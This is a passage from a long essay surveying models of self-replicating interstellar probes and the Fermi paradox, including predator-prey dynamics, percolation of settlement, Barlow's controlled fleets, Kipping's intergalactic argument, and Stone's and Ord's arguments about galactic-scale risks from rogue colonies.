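This removes the shortage of food that caused the cycles. The predators soon pass the number, roughly b_R / d_R, at which they destroy prey faster than the prey can copy themselves. Their number then keeps rising, whereas in Forgan's model hunger would bring it down again. The prey go extinct and the predators grow exponentially in their place, so the galaxy would fill with predators instead of explorers. In Chen and colleagues' main example, predators living on ore alone double in 0.92 units of time, only about a third longer than the 0.69 for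 the original, unmutated probes.

The outcome is the same if the mutation happens only once. New kinds of predator would presumably arise among the old ones and replace them in turn, but the total number of probes would keep growing. Chen and colleagues therefore agree with Forgan that predators don't resolve the Fermi paradox, and think predators would reduce the number of probes even less than he found.

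The extinction of the prey is less certain than the survival of replicators in general. Chen and colleagues leave out travel between stars and treat the ore as practically unlimited. If the ore at a star could support only a small number of predators (fewer than b_R / d_R), the prey there would survive alongside them. Whether or not the prey died out, there would be machines for us to find.

Chen and colleagues also advise against designing a probe to stop mining, or shut down, once it no longer recognises its own kind, although this seems sensible. Linking recognition to mining makes a mutation more likely to damage both at once. The result might be predators that can feed only on other probes, and the fleet would then fall into cycles like Forgan's instead of growing exponentially. They count this as a failure because they assume the makers want the fleet to keep growing. Makers who were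 more afraid of a runaway would prefer the cycles, so they should link the two abilities.

### Why predators cannot catch the front

In both models, predators and prey at the same star meet freely. Wiley doubts that predators would catch the exploring probes at all. Prey animals on Earth rest and wander, whereas exploring probes fly outwards in all directions at top speed, and intercepting one between stars would be extremely difficult. The explorers have to stop to copy themselves, but so do predators if they are to multiply. If a predator appears 100 light-years behind the front, its descendants will still be 100 light-years behind after a million years, unless they travel faster than the explorers.

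Predators with the same engines as their prey could catch up by stopping less often. The front of Tipler's fastest fleet advances at 2.5% of light speed, half the speed of a ship that never stops. Predators that left the home star when the front was 250 light-years away, and traveled without stopping, would reach it 10,000 years later, at 500 light-years. By then the outermost five light-years of the fleet's territory would contain about 64,000 stars, but the number of predators would not have grown, because they would not have stopped to copy themselves. Wiley similarly argues that such predators could overtake the explorers in only one direction.

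Wiley concedes that predators arising close to the front could block the explorers in that direction and leave a region beyond them unvisited, which he calls a predator shadow. If enough predators appeared on all sides of the home star, they could confine the whole fleet. He thinks this probably doesn't explain the missing probes, because fleets from many civilisations could together cover the galaxy even if predators confined each one, and because the necessary mutations should be rare.

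Wiley is confident about mutations partly because he compares copying a probe to dividing a human cell. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject that comparison because a probe would have complex software and many components that each correspond to a cell. They still agree with him that predators are not a good enough reason to leave replicating probes out of the debate.

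The geometric argument applies only to probes at the front. Nicholson and Forgan note that probes which stay to watch a star they have already explored would be open to attack. If a fleet came here, it probably came long ago, so the solar system would now lie far behind the front, and predators would have had plenty of time to arrive. Wiley's argument is therefore a good reason to think that explorers would have reached us, but it gives little reason to think they would still be here. Whether any probes remained would depend on the populations that Forgan, and separately Chen and colleagues, tried to model.

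### Releasing hunters on purpose

The makers of a runaway fleet might build predators to stop it. Kipping traces this idea to Sagan and Newman, who suggested in 1983 that some civilisations built machines to prey on von Neumann probes, and to a 1979 paper by Stull. He dismisses the idea because of Forgan's result. This dismissal is a little hasty, because Forgan modelled accidental mutants, and a designer could choose better rates. Since the steady number of prey is d_P / b_P, predators that lasted ten times as long would leave 100 prey at each star instead of 1,000.

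Better hunters of this kind would still leave survivors, because they need prey to multiply. If the designers also let them mine, they might destroy the whole runaway fleet, but they would then become a runaway fleet themselves, like the predators that Chen and colleagues describe.

Hunters also combine badly with some other controls. Suppose the owners withhold a supply that both populations need, and each then loses an extra share k of its machines per unit of time. The balance moves to

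R = (d_P + k) / b_P and P = (b_R − k) / d_R

With Forgan's rates and k at 0.2, the number of runaway machines rises from 1,000 to 1,200 and the number of hunters falls from 450 to 300. The shortage harms the runaway machines directly, but it helps them more by reducing the number of hunters. To avoid this, the owners would have to build hunters that didn't depend on the same supply.

Hunters that cannot copy themselves would be safer, and they could also be more thorough. The 1980 lunar team proposed something similar, a steady supply of predator machines. If a plant keeps building hunters, their number doesn't fall when prey become scarce, so they can keep searching for the last machine. If they destroy machines twice as fast as the machines copy themselves, a colony that would otherwise double every year halves every year, and after twenty years a million machines are reduced to about one.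 This might work on the Moon if the owners started early and the last few machines were no harder to find than the rest. Between stars, the plant would have to send hunters to every system the runaway machines had reached, or copy itself in each one.

Replicating hunters, on the other hand, would give monitors a second fleet to watch indefinitely, because both populations keep copying themselves even when they are in balance. At Forgan's rates, about 430 hunters wear out and are replaced at each star every million years. Ellery puts the number of stars in the habitable zone at about 12 billion. If one copying in a hundred million produced a hunter that could mine, or that attacked the wrong machines, such a hunter would appear somewhere in the zone about every 20 years. A generation counter would be little help, because it would stop the hunters while there were still prey to hunt.

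Hunting would also change the prey. Machines that hid well, or that the hunters failed to recognise, would leave more copies, and the hunters would then have to change to keep up. Ellery thinks error correction and generation limits are essential to prevent such an arms race. The makers could build these safeguards into the hunters, but a runaway fleet may already have lost them.

### Hunters and prey that can plan

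The Lotka–Volterra equations assume that machines meet at random and always react in the same way. That fits bacteria better than probes that must choose their own destinations and repair themselves. Chen and colleagues accept that simple models are unlikely to be complete, and suggest that makers who expected rivals might program their probes to evade, fight or cooperate with them. The intelligent probes that Wiley expects could presumably recognise a predator and warn one another.

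If the probes could plan, each side could change rates that the equations treat as fixed. Prey could lower d_R by stopping work and hiding when hunters approached, and hunters could raise it by sharing their sightings. Hunters that lived on prey would also have a reason to leave some alive to reproduce. Hunters built only to destroy every replicator might instead store enough supplies to keep searching long after mindless predators would have died out. The cycles of eight or nine million years and the thousand survivors at each star are therefore poor guides to what intelligent machines would do.

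The limits on travel apply to any machine, however well it plans. A hunter with the same engines as its prey can still catch up only by stopping less often, and a few hunters can't be at 64,000 stars at once. Some intelligent hunters would still need prey while others could use ore, but a hunter without mining equipment might work out how to build some from the machines it captured, which can mine. The makers might need intelligent hunters to catch prey that can plan, but the more capable the hunters were, the less the makers could rely on a shortage of prey to stop them.

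## Replicating civilisations kept apart by distance

The distances that protect a spreading fleet from hunters might also keep civilisations from meeting. Kowald proposes that civilisations stay apart because their machines stop copying themselves properly. Others assume that copying works, and suggest that the ships' range, the timing of launches or chance keeps civilisations apart.

### Settlement as percolation

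Percolation theory deals with liquids seeping through porous material. If enough pores connect, the liquid gets all the way through, and if too few do, it soon stops. Landis (1993), in *The Fermi paradox*, applied the same mathematics to interstellar settlement, and published the idea in a journal in 1998. The model rests on three assumptions:

- Ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few neighbouring stars.
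- Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops a culture of its own.
- With probability P that culture founds further colonies, and otherwise it never does.

The outcome depends on whether P is above or below a critical value, Pc. Below it, settlement always ends after a finite number of colonies, because colonies that don't want to expand eventually surround all those that do. Above it, settlement can continue forever but leaves small voids enclosed by unwilling colonies. Close to Pc, both the settled and the empty regions can be enormous, and Earth might lie in an empty one.

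Pc can be estimated roughly from the number of neighbours each colony has. If a colony has N neighbours and one of them founded it, N − 1 remain. Settlement can continue only if each colony founds, on average, more than one other that also expands, so P × (N − 1) must exceed 1. Wiley reports that Landis thought N was about 5, but used a cubic grid with N = 6 and P = 1/3 as an example. For that grid, the rough estimate of Pc is 1/5, but the true value is about 0.31 because branches of the settlement compete for the same stars. Landis's value of 1/3 is therefore just above the threshold, where large empty regions are common. If P were 1/2, only about 2% of stars would remain unvisited.

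Wiley mainly objects that the barriers would not last. When a colony on the outer shell dies, its star becomes vacant and the expanding colonies trapped inside can get past it. An unwilling colony may also become willing to expand. In one of Wiley's simulations, each colony had a 1% chance of switching at every step. In a shell of 100 unwilling colonies, the chance that none switched would be 37% in one step and about 0.004% over ten. Given enough time, even a tiny chance of switching lets settlers reach every star.

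Hair and Hedman (2012), in *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations*, tested Landis's explanation with a three-dimensional simulation of settlers spreading through evenly distributed habitable systems. Ships flew at no more than 1% of light speed, and the runs covered up to 250,000 years. According to Centauri Dreams, settlers got about 500 light-years from home in that time, fast enough to fill the galaxy in under 50 million years. Most large gaps filled in later, and the largest one found inside settled space was about 30 light-years across.

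A gap of that size centred on the Sun would contain 52 stars, by Wiley's count, and settlers at its edge, only 15 light-years away, could have picked up our early radio broadcasts and replied decades ago. Hair and Hedman therefore think it highly unlikely that Earth lies in a void large enough to have kept us undiscovered. This counts heavily against Landis's explanation but doesn't refute it, because Hair and Hedman simulated only a tiny part of the galaxy. Larger gaps might remain elsewhere, particularly if habitable systems are unevenly spread.

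The explanation is weaker still if the settlers are machines. P is then the chance that a factory works and sends out copies, rather than a measure of a colony's culture, and the factory's makers would want it to be close to 1. Machines with a range of 100 light-years would also have far more stars within reach, about 15,000, so P would need to be only a few in 15,000 for the fleet to keep spreading.

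Wiley also discusses a travel limit that comes from population growth, which McInnes called the "light cage". If a population grows at a rate g per year and keeps a constant density, the radius of its territory must grow at g/3 per year. The edge reaches the maximum speed of expansion, v, at a radius of

R = 3v / g

At 1% growth a year, the radius R is 300 light-years even if the edge moves at the speed of light, and 15 light-years if it moves at a twentieth of that speed. Beyond this radius the population becomes more and more crowded, and McInnes argued that it would collapse. But the limit applies only to populations that keep growing everywhere, so machines that make a few copies at each star and then stop would never reach it.

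### Barlow's six regions

In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, the mathematician Martin Barlow (2012) imagined machines instead of settlers. His probes would fly up to 100 light-years at 1% of light speed, then spend 1,000 years building a factory and the next probes. The fleet would advance at 0.91% of light speed and explore the galaxy in about 10 million years, over about 1,000 generations.

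Barlow wanted people to keep control of this fleet. Each colony would report to the one that founded it and take instructions from it. Every 100 years the colonies nearest Earth would request permission to continue, and if 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would order the whole fleet to stop building probes. The order would travel about 110 times as fast as the edge of the fleet, so the edge would advance only about 1% further before the order caught up. After the first million or so systems, most probes would lack the equipment to replicate, which would reduce the number of full copies about a thousandfold. These precautions are sensible, but the order would not stop a colony that had lost the ability to obey it.

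Barlow then asked what the galaxy would look like if other civilisations did the same. The answer depends on two numbers. T is the average time in years between one civilisation arising in the galaxy and the next, and L is how long a civilisation or its probes remain active. They divide the possibilities into six regions:

| Barlow's name | Condition | Situation at a typical star |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | T above 10 billion | Probably no other civilisation has ever arisen in the galaxy |
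| Pompeii | T below 10 billion, L less than T | Others have existed, but usually only ruins remain |
| Galactic hegemony | T above 10 million, L greater than T | One civilisation explores the whole galaxy before a rival appears |
| Multiple zones | T below 10 million, L³ above 10^14 × T | The fleets of several civilisations cover the galaxy between them |
| Two-way SETI | L greater than T, L³ between 10^10 × T and 10^14 × T | Radio signals arrive from living civilisations, but no probes do |
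| One-way SETI | L greater than T, L³ below 10^10 × T | Signals arrive only from civilisations that have since died |

SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The factor of L³ appears because a longer-lived civilisation has more contemporaries, and each of them has had time to explore a larger area. If the galaxy is a disc of radius R and fleets advance at speed v, the average number of civilisations whose active fleets have reached a given star is

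M = v² × L³ / (3 × T × R²)

If a civilisation arises every 10,000 years and lasts 100,000 years, ten exist at any time. By the end of its life, each has explored everything within 1,000 light-years, which is 1/2,500 of a disc 50,000 light-years in radius. Its territory averages a third of that size over its lifetime, so the ten together cover about 0.13% of the galaxy. In this scenario, which falls in Barlow's "two-way SETI" region, a typical star would have no active probes nearby, although radio signals from several living civilisations could reach it.

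This isolation disappears quickly if civilisations last longer. If L is a million years, M rises a thousandfold to about 1.3, and only about a quarter of stars lie outside every territory.

L includes the lifetime of the probes, so isolation requires every civilisation and its machines to be short-lived. Machines that repair and replace themselves might last for many millions of years. Barlow's safeguard would shorten their activity, because the fleet would stop building probes soon after its makers died out or lost interest. A galaxy of cautious civilisations could therefore have few active probes even if none had refused to build them. But every civilisation would have to be cautious, and Barlow sees fewer objections to the simpler answer that no other civilisations exist.

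Even if every civilisation were cautious, they would leave abandoned machines behind. In the example with ten civilisations, about 460,000 would have arisen since the Sun formed. If each visited 1/2,500 of the galaxy's stars, probes would have reached the solar system about 180 times. Short lifetimes can explain why no probe is working here now, but not why we have found no old factories or mines.

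In the "galactic hegemony" region, the explanation is instead that one civilisation controls the galaxy and chooses to leave us alone. An earlier simulation by Hair, which Centauri Dreams also describes, makes such dominance more plausible. It suggested that the first civilisation could have had tens or even hundreds of millions of years before the next arose. Only that civilisation would then need a policy of non-interference, but all its colonies would have to follow it for an extremely long time.

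Timing alone is a poor explanation for why self-replicating probes from different civilisations would miss each other. Long (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Variance Explanation for the Fermi Paradox*, points out that probes from two civilisations could pass through the same region millions of years apart and never meet. This explanation works for probes that don't replace themselves. In Long's calculations, a million such probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would stop spreading after about 1,000 years, about 100 light-years from home. But if each probe makes more than one working copy on average, the population grows and spreads, and later arrivals should find it still there.

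### Settlers among moving stars

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the movement of stars, which Landis treated as fixed. Stars near the Sun drift relative to one another at about 30 kilometres a second, so a star out of range today may come within range later. The "Aurora effect", named after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, is the possibility that many planets look habitable but are unsuitable for settlers.

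How easily settlement spreads depends on the number of usable systems within range, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues measure by

η = f × ρ × d³

Here f is the share of systems that settlers can use, ρ is the density of stars and d is the range of a ship. If the stars stood still, settlers could reach nearly every usable system once η passed about 0.88, which means three or four usable systems within range. For ships with a range of ten light-years, η near the Sun is 2.3 × f, so at least 38% of systems would have to be usable to pass that threshold.

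When fewer systems are usable, settlers have to wait for one to pass nearby, but their own stars carry them across the galaxy while they wait. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres a second and would carry settlers across the galaxy in 300 million years, however slow their ships were. Over long periods, stellar motion lets settlers get past the barriers in Landis's model.

Empty regions return if settlements die. When a settlement lasts T_s years on average and needs T_l years to found another, the share of usable systems that are occupied settles at

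X = 1 − T_l / T_s

If T_l is longer than T_s, settlement should die out. In one simulation, settlements lasted 125,000 years and needed about 210,000 years to found another, yet some survived. By chance, a few usable systems lay close together, and settlers kept recolonising them. This produced a "galactic archipelago" of inhabited clusters separated by large empty regions.

In one run where a few such clusters survived, a system had about an 89% chance of going at least a million years without being settled. In another example, with 3% of systems usable and settlements lasting a million years, the chance was about 10%. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues add that Earth's geology would probably have erased the traces of a brief settlement in the distant past, so we can't be sure that Earth was never settled.

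These results show that living settlers could inhabit much of the galaxy without having reached us recently. Caleb Scharf, one of the model's creators, conceded in Scientific American that machines are different. An archipelago forms partly because good planets are hard to find, but machines need only minerals and energy. Ellery expects the vast majority of stars in the galaxy's disc to have suitable raw material. That would put f close to 1, so even with a range of only ten light-years, η would be about 2.3, well above the threshold.

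Colony deaths would leave lasting voids among such machines only if colonies usually failed before they could replicate. Suppose a colony lasts 10,000 years, building a probe takes 1,000 years, and the flight takes another 1,000. With flight time t included, the formula becomes (T_s − T_l) / (T_s + t), which gives 82% of systems occupied. The rest would soon be occupied again, and almost none would stay empty for a million years.

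Geology is also a weaker explanation for the lack of evidence, because machines would probably work on the Moon or on asteroids, where no weather or moving continents would destroy their traces. Scharf concluded that either no civilisation has ever produced replicating explorers or we have missed the signs of them. He also wondered whether only carbon-based life can replicate reliably, which would make such machines impossible and explain why we have found none.

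### How little people have searched

We could easily have missed a small machine. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, Freitas considered probes between one and ten metres across. The surveys of 1985 could not have detected such a probe if it was farther from Earth than 0.01 to 1 times the Earth–Sun distance, which left at least 99.999% of the space around the Sun unsearched. Telescopes have improved, but a dark ten-metre object in the middle of the asteroid belt would still be hundreds of times too faint for the best wide surveys.

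Freitas also calculated that 99.96% of the solar system's surface area had not been examined at the necessary resolution. That figure exaggerates the gap, because about nine-tenths of the area belongs to the four giant planets, which have no solid ground. About 97% of the solid surface of planets and large moons was unexamined. Orbiters have since photographed most of the Moon at around a metre per pixel and a small part of Mars in finer detail. A camera would still miss anything buried, and a machine a few metres across would fill only a few pixels and look much like a boulder.

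Old mines would be just as easy to overlook. Each of Barlow's probes weighs about 10 million tonnes with fuel, so 10,000 of them would need about 100 billion tonnes of material. A single asteroid less than five kilometres across could supply that, and nobody would notice it was missing.

### The traces Ellery would look for

A search would be more practical with a specific target. Ellery doubts that asteroids are the best place to start, because material processed by a replicator would be hard to distinguish from material altered by natural events. He prefers the Moon, which he considers an ideal manufacturing base, and proposes two kinds of evidence.

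One possible sign of a probe is nuclear waste. Ellery thinks a probe could build reactors on the Moon similar to Britain's early Magnox reactors, which ran on unenriched uranium. When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments eventually become neodymium-144 and barium-137. Reactor waste would therefore contain unusually large amounts of these isotopes compared with thorium-232, which occurs naturally in lunar rock. Ellery suggests looking for abnormal ratios of thorium to either isotope.

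Stable isotopes left by a nuclear reactor are good evidence because they do not decay. At Oklo in Gabon, scientists identified natural reactors from their altered isotopes about two billion years after the reactors shut down. Those reactors depended on groundwater, which the Moon lacks, so a similar deposit there would be hard to explain naturally.

Finding a probe by its nuclear waste would be difficult, however. A reactor that produced one megawatt of heat for a thousand years would leave only about 13 kilograms of neodymium-144. If the waste stayed in one place, a spacecraft would have to sample almost exactly the right spot, and people have brought back material from only about a dozen sites. If it spread through the soil, the natural neodymium would hide it. The search would also miss any probe that used solar power.

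The other evidence would be a deliberate gift. Ellery suggests that a probe might bury an artefact on the Moon, along with asteroid material, in return for the resources it had used. Only a civilisation with enough technology could find and recover it. He thinks a universal constructor like von Neumann's would be an obvious gift.

This is much more speculative than the search for waste, since it assumes the makers believed in trade and expected someone to come looking. A survey for buried metal or out-of-place asteroid material could still be worthwhile, because it might also reveal abandoned equipment. But anyone who found a working constructor would have to decide whether to switch on a replicator without understanding its limits.

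### The intergalactic argument

So far the isolation explanations have had to account only for the stars of one galaxy. The June 2026 model by Kipping covers the whole universe and depends on just three quantities: how often a galaxy produces an unstoppable expansion, how fast it travels, and how early in cosmic history the first could begin. The share of galaxies that such expansions have reached is

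F = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of expansions that would have begun early enough, and close enough, to reach a given galaxy by now. These are the launch rates at which half of all galaxies would already be full:

| Speed | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Galaxies per launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million |
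| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion |

The later starting date is deliberately cautious. It allows 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, based on the age of a known planetary system, and another 4.5 billion for intelligent life to evolve, as on Earth. Filling 99.9% of galaxies would take only ten times as many launches as filling half of them, since X is 6.9 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

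This makes the requirement much stricter for any explanation based on restraint or isolation. If every galaxy had produced 10,000 civilisations, a million galaxies would have produced 10 billion. One unstoppable expansion among those 10 billion would be enough to fill half the universe, given a speed of a tenth of light speed and the earlier starting date. A void of a few hundred light-years around the Sun would offer no protection, because Kipping assumes that a galaxy fills completely soon after the first machines arrive.

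*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) makes a similar, earlier argument. It concludes that civilisations expanding between galaxies might exist and be visible, but must be so rare that any we saw would almost certainly be at a cosmological distance.

Two assumptions limit what Kipping's model rules out. He assumes that expansion leaves no room for new observers like us, so the calculation doesn't exclude fleets that place a few quiet machines at each star. He also assumes that the machines can cross between galaxies. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away, a flight of 25 million years at a tenth of light speed, with no asteroids to mine for spare parts along the way. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether any material device could survive such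 travel and keep copying itself accurately. Distance may therefore explain isolation between galaxies much better than isolation within one.

Our own existence is weak evidence that few galaxies are full, since people could have arisen only in an empty one. Kipping also considers the self-indication assumption, which favours universes that contain more observers. If civilisations and launches become common together, the number of observers is greatest when about 63% of galaxies are full, because fewer launches would suggest that civilisations are rarer, and more would leave them fewer places to arise. That would make unstoppable expansions fairly likely to exist. But philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, as Kipping acknowledges.

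Looking at other galaxies avoids this difficulty if a full galaxy looks different from an empty one. If machines set out from a galaxy 100 million light-years away at a tenth of light speed, we would see the change there 900 million years before they arrived. At 99% of light speed, we would have only about one million years of warning. If slow expansions are common, they should therefore be visible in many parts of the sky. A fast one could already be on its way from a galaxy that still looks untouched.

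## Whether one rogue colony could endanger a galaxy

Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that spreading to other stars could make civilization less safe. Supporters of space settlement often describe it as insurance, because a disaster that destroyed one world would leave the others intact, and few disasters could cross the great distances between them. Stone's concern is that a few dangers, including replicators, could spread from star to star by themselves. Every new colony is one more place where such a danger could begin, and the other colonies might be too far away to prevent it.

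### The arithmetic of many colonies

Stone sorts disasters by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars threaten one planet, and exploding stars threaten a few neighbouring systems, so a civilisation that spreads far enough can survive them. Stone also lists dangers that could destroy a civilisation of any size, including replicators, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay (a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light).

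Colonies light-years apart would largely govern themselves, and their aims would drift apart. Any of them might start one of these disasters, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the likeliest motive is a wish to end suffering on a galactic scale. If each of N systems has a chance p of starting such a disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

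Suppose that p is one in a trillion and that people have settled 100 billion systems. The chance that a disaster starts somewhere is then about 10% in the first century, 63% within a thousand years and 99.995% within ten thousand. The chance that a disaster destroys the galaxy in those periods is lower, because even one moving at light speed would cover only a small part of the Milky Way in its first thousand years.

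The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on Stone's essay, weighed this risk against the protection that settling more planets provides. In his model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, so civilisation ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The risk of this is about 10% per century for a civilisation on one planet and about 1% for a civilisation on two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, then rises as planets are added, reaching 63% with a million planets.

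Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern holds for many others. Each extra planet adds less protection than the last but just as much danger. To hold the total risk for 100 billion systems at 1% per century, each system would have to keep its own risk below one in ten trillion. Ord counts governments rather than people because a well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizens. Doubling the number of independent systems might therefore double the risk, even though doubling the population of a system need not.

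### If colonies are alike, or become safer

The formula assumes that colonies act independently and that p never changes. Relaxing either assumption can alter the result enormously:

| Assumption | Chance within 1,000 years | Chance if the colonies last forever |
|---|---|---|
| Independent colonies, constant p | 63% | Certain |
| p falls by 10% each century | 48% | 63% |
| p halves each century | 18% | 18% |
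| p in the nth century is 1/n of its first value | 25% | Certain, but takes over a million years to pass 63% |
| All colonies always make the same choice | 1 in 100 billion | Certain, but takes 100 trillion years to pass 63% |
| One chance in ten that such a disaster is possible at all | 6% | 10% |

As the table shows, p has to fall fast enough for the total risk over all future centuries to stay finite. Ord's condition is that the risk must fall by some constant fraction each century, which might require a permanent commitment to safety.

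Several readers objected to the assumption of independence. One of them, Michael St Jules, compared the problem to tossing a coin that may have heads on both sides. If it does, no number of tosses will produce tails. Similarly, if physics or good defences make a galactic disaster impossible, adding colonies does not make it likely. Our uncertainty about whether such a disaster is possible applies to all the colonies together, but the formula wrongly counts it as a separate risk for each one.

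A long record of survival would also be evidence that the risk is zero, just as a long run of heads is evidence that a coin has two heads. Stone replied that a civilisation could hardly tell complete safety from a very small risk. Suppose 100 billion colonies had gone 10,000 years without a disaster. If p were one in a trillion, they would have had only a 0.005% chance of lasting that long, so they could practically rule that value out. If p were one in a hundred trillion, they would have had a 90% chance, so they could not rule it out, even though a disaster would probably destroy them within the next few hundred thousand years.

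Similarity among colonies also protects better against bad decisions than against accidents. Colonies with the same laws and values might all refuse to build a weapon, but mutations in their replicators would still arise independently in each colony. Ord made this point about accidents in general. Even if all 100 billion colonies are well governed and cooperative, each one is another opportunity for something to go wrong.

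### Probes built to destroy civilisations

For replicators, Stone relies mainly on a scenario that the science fiction writer Charles Stross published in 2015. Stross imagined "griefers", beings who wreck things for others out of spite, launching a single von Neumann probe. The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* describes what would follow:

1. The probe reaches another star and takes its planets apart to build solar-powered computers, enough of them to capture all the star's light.
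2. The computers map the surrounding stars and look for oxygen in planets' atmospheres, artificial radio signals and other signs of life.
3. If they find any, they fire a Nicoll–Dyson beam, the combined output of a vast array of lasers that uses all the star's power. It could destroy an Earth-sized planet hundreds of light-years away in less than an hour.

Since the probe also copies itself, one launch could leave the galaxy without technological life until the stars burn out.

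With the Sun's full output and no losses, a Nicoll–Dyson beam could deliver enough energy to boil Earth's oceans in about ten seconds, or to blow the planet apart in about a week. Stone took the "N-D" in Stross's "N-D lasers" to mean "N-dimensional", a laser that might need unknown physics. A Nicoll–Dyson beam would need enormous engineering works but no new physics, so the scenario is somewhat more plausible than Stone's reading suggests.

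In *Beware general visible prey*, the economist Robin Hanson (2015) doubts that such a galaxy would stay quiet. He argues that some griefers would eventually try growing rapidly inside a region they controlled, and that once this succeeded on a large enough scale, the others could hardly stop them. This weakens the idea that hostile probes explain why the sky looks empty, but it doesn't mean such probes would be harmless.

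Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, long enough for a fleet of these probes to cross the galaxy many times, yet nothing has sterilised the planet. As with other runaways, our survival is only weak evidence against this danger.

Stone puts the chance that self-replicating machines are possible at 100%, and the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75%. Both figures are guesses, as Stone says. The 100% figure is reasonable for replicators in general, since even Marinko, the metallurgist who doubts current designs, accepts that physics permits such machines. The 75% figure concerns a much more capable machine that can overcome defenders who may have had thousands of years to prepare.

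The 75% is also the highest risk of galactic destruction that the formula can give for replicators alone, however many colonies there are, because it leaves a 25% chance that a settled galaxy could always defeat such machines. Stone gets close to certainty only by combining replicators with nine other dangers. If all ten estimates are independent, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one danger is both possible and deadly enough to destroy a galaxy. But two of the ten are superintelligent AI and hostile aliens, which would presumably use weapons from elsewhere on the list. Without those two the figure is about 93%, and much of what remains comes from vacuum decay. *Vacuum Decay*, a survey of 20 physicists, found an average credence of 46% that our vacuum is unstable enough to decay in principle. Nobody could stop vacuum decay once it had begun, but other machines can destroy replicators.

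Stone has since become less confident. In a February 2026 sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone gives a 20% to 70% chance that galactic dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation, "depending on the day".

### Whether settled systems could defend themselves

Many readers of the first essay thought a developed civilisation would survive an attack by replicators. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Stross's probes kill civilisations before those civilisations become powerful. A civilisation that already had advanced technology could watch for hostile machines and destroy what they built before it became dangerous. Another reader, Sharmake, argued in the same discussion that a civilisation with one Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light, would be almost impossible to exterminate unless our physics is badly wrong.

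Stone originally expected attackers to win, comparing them to nuclear weapons, which could destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build. Stone also thought that a replicator able to study a system's defences and redesign itself would eventually find a weapon to overcome them. The nuclear comparison is less convincing between stars, because an attack would take years rather than minutes to arrive and many targets could move, unlike a missile's target on Earth.

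Finnveden's main argument for the defender is that a distant attacker must concentrate energy on a small spot, so the target can survive by moving unpredictably. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was 100 years ago, and its beam takes another 100 years to arrive. If a space habitat could change its speed by about 50 metres a second without warning, it might by then be anywhere within twice the Earth–Sun distance of its expected position. A beam wide enough to cover that region would be no brighter than sunlight on Earth, even if it carried the full power of the Sun.

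Planets can't dodge in this way, so a civilisation might have to live in habitats to use this defence. The defence also depends on keeping attackers at a distance. If an attacker is one light-year away, the delay is only two years, and the habitat would need to change its speed by about five kilometres a second.

In the sequel, Stone suggests surrounding systems with fields of debris to destroy anything that arrives at extreme speed. At a tenth of light speed, a collision with a one-gram grain would release as much energy as about 100 tonnes of TNT. That might stop a missile, but a probe designed to land would have to brake anyway and could do so before reaching the debris. The field would also do little against a beam.

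By 2026 Stone had come to think that physics favours the defender, and described self-replicating spacecraft as "potentially easy to defend against". An important exception is machines released into uninhabited space, where they could grow in power before anyone confronted them. Even if people had settled 99% of the roughly 17,000 stars within 100 light-years of the Sun, about 170 would be empty, and a hostile colony that captured the light of one of them would have as much power as a defended system.

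Neighbours could see this happening, because the star would fade in visible light and glow in the infrared. But if they were ten light-years away, their ships, travelling at a tenth of light speed, would not arrive until about 110 years after it began. Defenders therefore have the greatest advantage when they already have machines in the empty systems as well as the settled ones.

### Whether distant colonies could escape

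Jelle Donders suggested in a comment on Stone's essay that some colonies could outrun a disaster. If ships left in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, they would separate at nearly twice that speed, and nothing that began near one could reach the other.

Another reader, Dan Keys, corrected the physics. Speeds close to that of light do not add in the ordinary way. If two ships leave the same place in opposite directions at speeds u and v, each measures the other's speed as

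(u + v) / (1 + u × v / c²)

where c is the speed of light. Two ships at 70% of light speed therefore recede from each other at about 94% of it, not 140%, and a signal from one can still catch the other. The expansion of the universe would eventually separate them for good, but only after about 20 billion years, by an estimate that Keys obtained from an AI model and Donders thought accurate. Donders accepted the correction. Against a disaster that moved at light speed, he concluded, civilisation could survive only as a thin shell racing outwards while the disaster consumed everything inside it.

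Replicators are easier to escape than a beam because they travel more slowly than light. Settlers who moved as fast as the replicators would keep their lead, as Wiley's explorers do over predators. A beam travels at the speed of light, so it would reach settlers with a lead of 1,000 light-years after 2,000 years if they fled at half that speed, and after 100,000 years if they fled at 99% of it. In both cases, they would by then be far beyond the few hundred light-years over which Stross's beam is supposed to work.

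Running away protects only the settlers at the edge, who would lose their lead if they stopped for long to build new ships. Everyone in the older systems would still need a defence.

### Torres, Ćirković and wars between colonies

Stone's formula does not require a motive for attack, but an earlier dispute was largely about motives. In the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres (2018) concluded that colonising space might make human extinction more likely. Torres argued that settlers on Mars, and later on planets of other stars, would adapt to different environments and become new species, much as animals do on islands. Their cultures, religions and politics would diverge too.

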